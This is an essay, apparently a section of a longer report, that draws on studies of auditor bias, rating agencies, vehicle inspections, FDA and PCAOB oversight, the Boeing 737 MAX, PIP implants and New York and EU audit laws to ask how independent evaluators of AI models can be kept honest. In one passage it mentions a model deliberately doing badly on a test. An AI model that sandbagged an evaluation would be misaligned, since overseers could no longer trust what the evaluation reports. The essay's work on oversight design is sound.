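This is a reason to let AI evaluators spend part of an inspection where they think the danger is greatest. However, the inspectors in Gujarat worked for the regulator, so it would be safer to give this freedom to auditors the developer didn't choose.

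### Bias that auditors don't notice

Auditors may favour a client without realising it when they weigh ambiguous evidence, though presumably not when they invent a pollution reading. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this unconscious bias "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for, using 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the others imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

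The difference is modest, and a related difference in how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items could have been due to chance. But the first difference appeared even though no money was at stake and none of the auditors had met the client. They also had reasons to guard against bias, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned auditor bias.

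In another experiment, the researchers put 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's worth. They earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

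The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure. The private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers who received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business from the client.

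A third experiment, with another 112 people and only flat fees, varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers, at $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but this difference was also small enough to be due to chance. Of all the advisers, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's figure, but only 25% were that close.

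These results show that bias can survive a reward for accuracy, but not how much the reward helped, because every adviser was offered it. The reward was also only three dollars, and a professional with a licence to lose might try harder. The advisers had just spent time serving one side, whereas an auditor is supposed to be neutral from the start. Even so, a flat fee didn't make them impartial while they were working for a buyer or a seller. The Gujarat experiment combined a flat fee with an auditor the plant hadn't chosen.

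### Changing who selects the auditor

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested the choice of auditor more directly by moving the power to hire and fire auditors from a company's managers to its investors in laboratory markets. Auditors then compromised their independence in a significantly smaller share of cases, and further analysis suggested that the market as a whole became better off.

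Investors are a favourable case because they lose money if they pick an auditor who misleads them. An oversight body isn't harmed by a bad AI audit in the same way, and its officials may prefer an auditor that causes no trouble. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a closer case, an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China in which independence also improved when the regulator designated the auditor. However, the participants were answering a survey, so this is weaker evidence of what auditors would do with a real client.

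### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat researchers could measure false reporting because auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and procedures, and because the law set a limit for each pollutant. They also had about 1,100 pairs of readings, enough for much of the random variation to average out.

Some AI audit results can be checked by repeating the test. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 480 of 500 harmful requests, a second team can send the same requests to the same version of the model at little cost. There may still be no agreed standard for how many refusals are enough.

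Many of the most important findings are judgements, such as whether a model would give an amateur real help with a weapon, or whether it deliberately does badly on a test. Repeating such an assessment is expensive, and two honest experts may disagree. Suppose an oversight body has a second evaluator repeat ten inspections of frontier models, which could take years, and trusts the first evaluator if their conclusions match at least seven times. If an honest evaluator's conclusions match the second's 80% of the time and a lenient one's match 60% of the time, the body will wrongly distrust an honest evaluator about 12% of the time and trust a lenient one about 38% of the time.

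Back-checks, pay for accuracy and the detection of suspicious patterns therefore all depend heavily on having an independent measurement like a pollution reading. If evaluators kept concluding that models were just short of a dangerous capability, they might be slanting their reports, or developers might be holding their models just below the threshold. In Gujarat, an independent reading could distinguish between the equivalent explanations for pollution reports, but a second opinion on an AI model might only add to the disagreement.

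Random assignment and payment by someone other than the developer weaken an evaluator's reason to please the developer, even when its report contains opinions rather than measurements that someone could repeat. The laboratory studies of appointment are consistent with this. But the 80% improvement in Gujarat is a poor guide to what to expect in AI, because it includes the effect of back-checks and because some auditors there apparently hadn't been taking the measurements at all.

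Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI, because only a few evaluators may be able to test for a given danger, while Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI developers too, though a longer assignment raises the risk of capture.

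The accounting experiment may be more relevant to AI than the Gujarat trial, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases with no clear standard. If evaluators' bias is partly unconscious, fines and bonuses will reduce it less than they reduced invented pollution readings in Gujarat, and it matters more who evaluators think they are working for.

Researchers could test this directly by giving AI evaluators identical transcripts and telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a government agency had. The main difficulty would be recruitment, since the field is small and the accounting study used 139 auditors from a single firm.

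## What large records of inspections show in other industries

Experiments on auditors tend to be small, but regulators and companies hold records of thousands or even millions of inspections. Over the years, some of the auditors in these records gained new rivals, changed who they charged or kept returning to the same client. Researchers can check whether the auditors' findings changed at the same time. The auditors weren't assigned to these situations at random, so other causes might explain each result.

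### Who pays

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging borrowers for its ratings in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then began charging borrowers too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once borrowers paid instead.

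After borrowers replaced investors as the ones paying S&P in 1974, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved the borrower about a tenth of a percentage point in interest. A change in the economy probably wasn't the cause, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. Something else might have changed at S&P that year, but its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better grade. This is good evidence that the payer affects the rating, but it doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid.

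Investors can also want generous ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to set aside more capital for low-rated bonds, so a lenient rating lets them hold a high-yield bond while setting aside less. An oversight body that pays an AI evaluator may likewise prefer a mild report if a worrying one would force it to confront a powerful company.

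Big brands often commission audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. According to a summary by the same researchers, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings for the same bond.

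### When the client can go elsewhere

Competition usually pushes firms to give customers what they want. A driver who takes an old car for an emissions test mostly wants it to pass.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State. Stations couldn't compete on price because the state fixed it. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and most stations also earned money from repairs. An extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would have failed.

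Better-maintained cars in neighbourhoods with many stations are unlikely to fully explain why stations with more neighbours passed more cars. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when they had more neighbours. The effect was also almost entirely confined to cars built before 2001, which were easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a stored fault from a car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed cars built before 2001 to take the test with two unfinished self-checks, and newer cars with only one.

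New stations responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established ones did. The new stations had few regular customers, couldn't offer a low introductory price, and often closed within a year. A new AI evaluator trying to win its first large contract could be in a similar position.

A much larger effect appears in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each town. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study 13 markets where the government let in another firm. After the new firm entered, the same vehicle at the same station was nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass its combined emissions and safety inspection. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars.

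Most of the increase came when a second firm entered a market that had only one. Later entrants made little difference, which could explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with many stations, they also found almost no effect.

Chilean stations can't do repairs or advertise. Government staff visit them unannounced, and the government rotates those staff so that they don't get too friendly with the stations. None of this prevented the rise in pass rates. However, 13 markets is a small number, and the estimates become smaller and noisier without an adjustment for each station's trend. Air pollution rose by about 20% after a new firm arrived, but that estimate comes from only seven of the markets, and the increase fades after two years. The researchers found no effect on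 road accidents.

Bond ratings provide more disputed evidence. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the effect of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting financial trouble. In one test, where Fitch's share was small, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ratings, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was large.

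Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that an agency could protect by keeping a good reputation. This resembles DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's income from other clients acts as a bond for its honesty. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tested and rejected several such explanations, but *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P's ratings of government debt rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another rival, DBRS, gained share. The vehicle tests are therefore better evidence that competition makes auditors lenient.

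Competition can help when the customer wants accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was wrong. Many bonds, by contrast, get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature. An AI evaluator working for a developer is more like a bond rating agency, because its client wants a good result and its mistakes may take years to appear.

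The Chilean result is the most worrying for oversight bodies. A sole evaluator might be fairly strict, but licensing one competitor might remove much of that strictness if the developer can choose between them. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single firm chosen by public tender. That suits car inspections because the work is routine. But an oversight body with a single AI evaluator would have nothing to compare the evaluator's reports with and no replacement if the evaluator's work deteriorated.

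Barahona and colleagues also suggest allowing several firms to operate but assigning each driver to one of them. An oversight body could similarly keep three or four evaluators in business and choose which one inspects each model. The evaluators would then compete for the oversight body's approval instead of the developer's.

### Experience and familiarity

Auditors get better at finding faults with practice, but they may also get used to a client. In the supply-chain records, audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less experience or training, and when a member had been to the factory before. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the same research, adds that training in auditing made a difference but general education did not. An oversight body choosing between AI evaluators should probably care more about how many models the evaluators' staff have tested than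 about what degrees they hold.

Fewer violations on a repeat visit might only mean that the factory had fixed what the auditors found last time, so researchers need another measure of how the factory was doing.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah) used product recalls to measure quality. It covered seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device factories. DOTmed (2017) reports 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants.

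An investigator's findings predicted later recalls well on the first visit to a plant but much less well on return visits, as Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The plants also seemed to get worse. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was 21% higher when the same investigator came a second time and 57% higher after a third visit. In Today's Medical Developments, Siemsen suggests that plants may relax their standards once they know the investigator.

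The records contain 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits, according to the study's online appendix, so the 57% figure is the less certain of the two. The FDA may also have sent the same investigators back to plants it already considered risky, in which case their familiarity with the plants didn't raise the recall risk. The researchers projected that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. That projection assumes that familiarity causes the additional recalls, which nobody has tested by rotating investigators at random.

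Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. If the agency had learned that these companies were safer than they looked, fewer of them should have defaulted, but their default rates were no lower.

Rotation is meant to preserve an auditor's general experience while preventing familiarity with any one client. This is easy in a large industry, where a team that inspects six of sixty companies a year can work for ten years without seeing the same one twice. If there are only six frontier developers, the team will be on its third visit to each of them in its third year, and it will have no other developers to gain experience with.

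Rotating whole organisations would also waste what they had learned about each developer's systems, and might leave nobody qualified to test for a particular danger. It makes more sense for an evaluator to keep its tools and records but send a different lead tester to each developer every year or two. The lead should be new to that developer, but experienced enough that its engineers can't easily talk them out of a finding. This wouldn't stop the evaluator's managers from wanting to keep the contract. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though the old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

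### The next job

In 2016 the finance researchers Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, these analysts had given their future employers inflated ratings, judging by other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They hadn't done this for the other companies they covered, so they weren't simply lenient. Some may have been hoping for a job, and others may have sincerely come to admire a company and then joined it, but in both cases people relying on the rating got an inflated one.

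A year earlier, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who brought cases over misleading company accounts. They found that lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the SEC had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively, although some subgroups showed signs of leniency. The best lawyers might have fought harder and also received better job offers, so the prospect of a job may not have caused the extra effort.

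The difference between the analysts and the lawyers may come from who later hired them. The analysts went to work for companies they had judged, and those companies benefited from favourable judgements. The lawyers joined firms that defend clients against the SEC, and those firms had reason to hire lawyers who had frightened their clients. An AI tester who moves to a developer they inspected is more like the analysts, unless the developer's security team does the hiring.

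Each analyst favoured only one company, which suggests a fairly easy check. When a tester leaves to work for a developer, the oversight body could have someone else redo the main judgements in the tester's last few reports on that developer. This would miss testers who softened their reports in the hope of a job but never got one.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron's collapse and other accounting scandals, the US government created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and report what the auditors failed to do. Some people want a similar body for AI, so it matters whether the inspections improved audits.

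Probably the best evidence comes from foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. Their auditors are subject to PCAOB inspection, but some countries didn't let the inspectors in. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that kept the inspectors out may differ in other ways, and more frequent warnings aren't necessarily more accurate, but all three results are consistent with inspection improving audits.

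The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, which let Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett study the effect of inspections. They reported in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Trust could rise without audits improving, so this is a little less direct as evidence about audit quality.

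Together these studies make it fairly likely that PCAOB inspections improved audits, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The studies are less helpful for an oversight body that lacks expertise, because PCAOB inspectors are mostly experienced accountants who can judge another accountant's file.

The PCAOB also sets minimum requirements for auditors, and these can backfire. Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality*, recount that the PCAOB's first major standard required so much detailed testing of companies' financial controls that auditors complained much of it was unnecessary. In 2007 the PCAOB removed many of the requirements, admitting that they could encourage a checklist approach.

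Gao and Zhang model how stricter minimum standards could eventually make audits worse. The chance that an auditor approves a bad project is

*p* × γ × (1 − *a*),

where *p* is the chance that the project is bad, γ is the chance that a bad project would get through with no audit work, and *a* is the amount of audit work, from 0 to 1. An expert auditor can tell which projects have a high γ and work harder on those.

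Suppose *p* is 10%, and γ is 0.1 for half of all projects and 0.9 for the rest. An expert who sets *a* at 0.2 for the easy projects and 0.8 for the difficult ones approves a bad project 1.3% of the time. Suppose a new standard then requires *a* to be at least 0.6 on every project. Expertise becomes less useful, because the auditor can no longer save effort on the easy projects. If auditors stop acquiring expertise and set *a* at exactly 0.6 on every project, they approve a bad one 2.0% of the time, even though they do more work on average.

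In the model, a higher minimum improves audits while the auditors still have the expertise they acquired earlier. A study of the first few years could therefore overstate the long-term benefit of a strict standard. Gao and Zhang also find that the best minimum is lower for complex tasks, which suggests keeping the compulsory part of an AI inspection short. The best minimum is higher where auditors' goals are more likely to differ from those of the people relying on them, so an oversight body that suspects its evaluators of laziness has a reason to make the compulsory part longer.

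### Few developers and rare failures

A large record can sometimes reveal manipulation without a second inspection. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of vehicle emissions readings dropped suddenly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An AI oversight body could look for the same pattern if evaluators gave numerical scores and the body moved the threshold, but it would need many scores to see it.

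Frontier AI won't produce a large record of inspections soon. Suppose an evaluator reports a serious concern in 20% of inspections at developers it hardly knows and 10% at developers it knows well. Even with an effect of familiarity this large, a study would need about 200 inspections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. If five developers each released four models a year and evaluators inspected every one, 400 inspections would take twenty years.

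Repeat inspections of five developers also aren't 400 independent cases. If an evaluator writes milder reports about one company than about another, the first company may be safer. Becker and Milbourn could compare more than twenty industries, and Barahona and colleagues could use dozens of towns where no new firm arrived as a comparison. Even so, Bae and colleagues' challenge shows how much a result can depend on how researchers adjust for differences between industries.

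Rare failures can be studied if the record is large enough. In Becker and Milbourn's data, only about 1% of more than 18,000 observations ended in default within three years, but that still gave them nearly 200 defaults to study. The FDA study had more recalls than plants. Frontier AI has no comparable record of the most serious harms, and no one should want to wait for enough of them to happen to create one.

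Audits of ordinary AI products, such as software that screens job applicants, could build up a useful record much sooner. A government would need to collect details of every audit from the start, including who chose the auditor, who paid, how often the same people had audited the company before and what went wrong with the product afterwards. The record could show whether payment and familiarity affect AI auditors as they seem to affect factory auditors and rating agencies. It would be much less useful for judging an auditor's ability to find a dangerous capability that no ordinary product has.

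## Four cases of oversight bodies that relied on others' inspections

Large sets of inspection records can show that auditors become more lenient when clients can go elsewhere, but rarely show who knew what, or why someone kept quiet. An official inquiry into a single failure sometimes reveals these details. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, for instance, a committee of the US House of Representatives collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews.

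Public bodies have also relied on others to inspect breast implants, hiring software and online platforms. Courts, public auditors or researchers have since examined how those arrangements worked. None of these cases involves a frontier AI model, though hiring software and the systems that recommend posts and videos often use machine learning.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every American-made aircraft before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. Under a programme it set up in 2005, it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer, whose employees check the company's designs against the FAA's rules.

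The delegates for the 737 MAX were therefore Boeing employees who reported to Boeing managers. They weren't external auditors, so the case is better evidence of how an oversight body loses its expertise than of how an outside auditor's aims drift.

The programme was meant for low-risk designs that engineers already understood well, and the FAA was supposed to stay involved in anything new or critical to safety. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how far the FAA departed from this. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The items it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS, new software that could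 push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a single sensor's reading.

The FAA could still check the delegates' work, but it had few people to do so. Its Boeing office had about 45 employees to oversee 1,500 delegates. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. A panel of aviation authorities commissioned by the FAA found that the office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience. Government auditors had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegates across the industry often picked up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead of safety concerns.

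The FAA also had less contact with the delegates than before. Under the older system, each delegate regularly coordinated with a contact at the FAA. Under the new one, Boeing chose the delegates, and its managers passed on what they thought the FAA needed. This spared the FAA's engineers a lot of questions, but they would have learned from some of those questions what was worrying people at Boeing.

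There is good evidence that Boeing's aims affected what its delegates did. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee they knew about the survey but didn't regard undue pressure as a significant issue.

The committee documented four occasions on which delegates failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, a delegate agreed that Boeing would describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An internal email had warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyers later pointed out that participants in the same meeting had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the record, this applied to internal use. Several delegates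 also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated in a simulator, a result the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of these delegates told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

But the delegates didn't all share Boeing's aims. In 2016 one of them asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and a delegate also raised the possibility that a faulty sensor could trigger it. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues at Boeing explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them. An inspector who shares the oversight body's goals can still be of little use to it if the two don't communicate.

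Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 without telling the FAA's Boeing office, which learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The panel of aviation authorities thought FAA engineers would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the 737 MAX, but much of the real authority passed to Boeing.

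Some of the divergence was within the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

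The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the aircraft's approval, unions representing FAA engineers had warned that the Boeing office wasn't putting significant resources into oversight. They also wrote that audits done months or years after delegates had approved a design would be unlikely to find unsafe features. The warning was available to anyone at the FAA, but major changes came only after the crashes.

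Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, even during the work to return the 737 MAX to service.

Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by outside experts, who published their report in February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. Since September 2022, the FAA has required manufacturers to investigate any interference with delegates and report the results. Delegates can also now speak to FAA certification officials at any time. This addresses the most obvious failure in the 737 MAX case, but a delegate who depends on Boeing for promotion may still hesitate to speak to them.

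The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was still weak and that it still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure. One of the office's 16 recommendations was that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining any delegated authority. In a letter, the Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FAA had promised to do this by 30 September 2025, six months after it was due to decide on Boeing's delegation.

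The FAA renewed the delegation in May 2025 for three years. On 29 September, a day before its deadline for the criteria, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Ten months later, the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, explaining that eight months of data had shown comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Neither announcement lists any criteria that Boeing had to meet.

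Alternating weeks is a sensible test that other oversight bodies could copy. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was evaluating it. The test also checked only whether finished aircraft were sound and matched their approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a 737 MAX could match that design and still be dangerous. So the results are weak evidence of whether delegates would now tell the FAA about a flaw in a new design.

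The FAA still seems to lack the people to find such a flaw itself. The transport department's deputy inspector general told Congress that a shortage of inspectors made it hard for the agency to complete inspections and retain institutional knowledge (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, 2026).

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The breast implant case is closer to AI auditing because the inspector was an outside company. A 1993 EU directive required manufacturers of high-risk medical devices to hire a "notified body", an organisation that a member state had designated, before selling their products. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. California plans much the same arrangement for its AI auditors, and the EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for some systems.

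The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the required standard. National authorities could supervise notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and inspect manufacturers, but they normally relied on the certificates these bodies issued.

PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts. The French authorities established this in 2010, when TÜV had been auditing the company for more than ten years. PIP became insolvent, so a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

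TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. If she was right, TÜV could have discovered the fraud without any knowledge of chemistry.

The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice (2017), ruled that the directive gave a notified body such as TÜV no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or go through the manufacturer's business records, but that the duty changed if evidence suggested something was wrong. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had argued in an opinion summarised by the European Court of Justice (2016) that a notified body must then do everything necessary to find out whether its certificate could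 stand, and the judges took a similar view.

This meant that the auditor had a duty to investigate only if it received a warning. But a company that is hiding something will try to keep warnings from its auditor, and an auditor that looks only at what the company has prepared for a scheduled visit is unlikely to find one by chance.

PIP's aims clearly differed from the public's, but it's much harder to tell whether TÜV's did. TÜV may have been an honest auditor deceived by a determined fraudster, or it may have had little wish to look harder at a paying client and chosen to do no more than the directive clearly required. Either explanation would lead us to expect eight scheduled visits and a clean certificate, which is the identification problem again. The courts didn't need to solve it because TÜV's liability depended on what it should have done, not on its motives.

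The EU court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from these bodies (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts had already disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question up to then had found TÜV not liable.

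A French appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable in 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 but accepted in a different case in 2020 that a notified body can owe damages to patients. An auditor deciding in 2005 how carefully to inspect PIP could hardly have known what missing a fraud would cost it.

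In 2017, the EU replaced the directive with a regulation that requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices. If the timing is random, a fraud that lasts two years has about a 40% chance of overlapping with a visit, and one that lasts five years or more is almost certain to. The inspectors would still have to test the right thing. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so the reform addresses auditors' ability to find fraud more directly than their willingness to look for it.

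### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require the publication of bias audits for commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It applies to software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says an employer may not use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. Enforcement began in July 2023.

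The city thus delegated the examination of the software to private auditors. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers only race and gender, so it wouldn't reveal that a tool unfairly rejected older or disabled applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using the tool however low the ratio is.

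The department could read employers' published audits and respond to complaints from the public, but it had much more trouble with employers that published nothing. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers their software that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

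Complaints didn't fill the gap. The department received two in the first two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants who don't know that software has screened them have no reason to complain, and complaints from those who do know may not reach the department. When the State Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, it routed only three correctly.

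The Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but even if only eight were real, the department would have caught one problem in nine.

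The Comptroller's staff back-checked the oversight body itself, a step further than the back-checks of auditors in Gujarat. Their results suggest that the department did its part badly and that better work was possible. The staff audit all kinds of public programmes and presumably aren't specialists in machine learning, yet they found much more in the same companies' documents. The department may have lacked training, time or interest, and the difference between the two counts doesn't show which.

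It also does not show whether the private auditors did their job. The comparison covered what employers had published, and nobody reran the auditors' calculations on the original data. An auditor could have chosen a favorable dataset or left out a group of applicants with unfavorable results without disclosing it, and the Comptroller's staff might not have noticed from the published summary.

Employers' aims are clearer, since they have little reason to announce that they use screening software or to publish an unfavourable ratio. In a newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits.

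DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department is supposed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its enforcement procedures and look for violations without waiting for complaints. The last of these should help most with silent employers. Repeating the comparison in a year or two would show whether the department's reviews have become more accurate.

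### Audits of online platforms in the EU

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, including the duty to deal with "systemic risks" such as threats to public health or elections. Each company chooses its own auditor, but the Act bars fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

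The European Commission, which supervises these companies, gets the full reports, and the public gets a version that may omit confidential information. The Commission can also demand data and investigate on its own. In its rules for the audits, it says their findings can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision".

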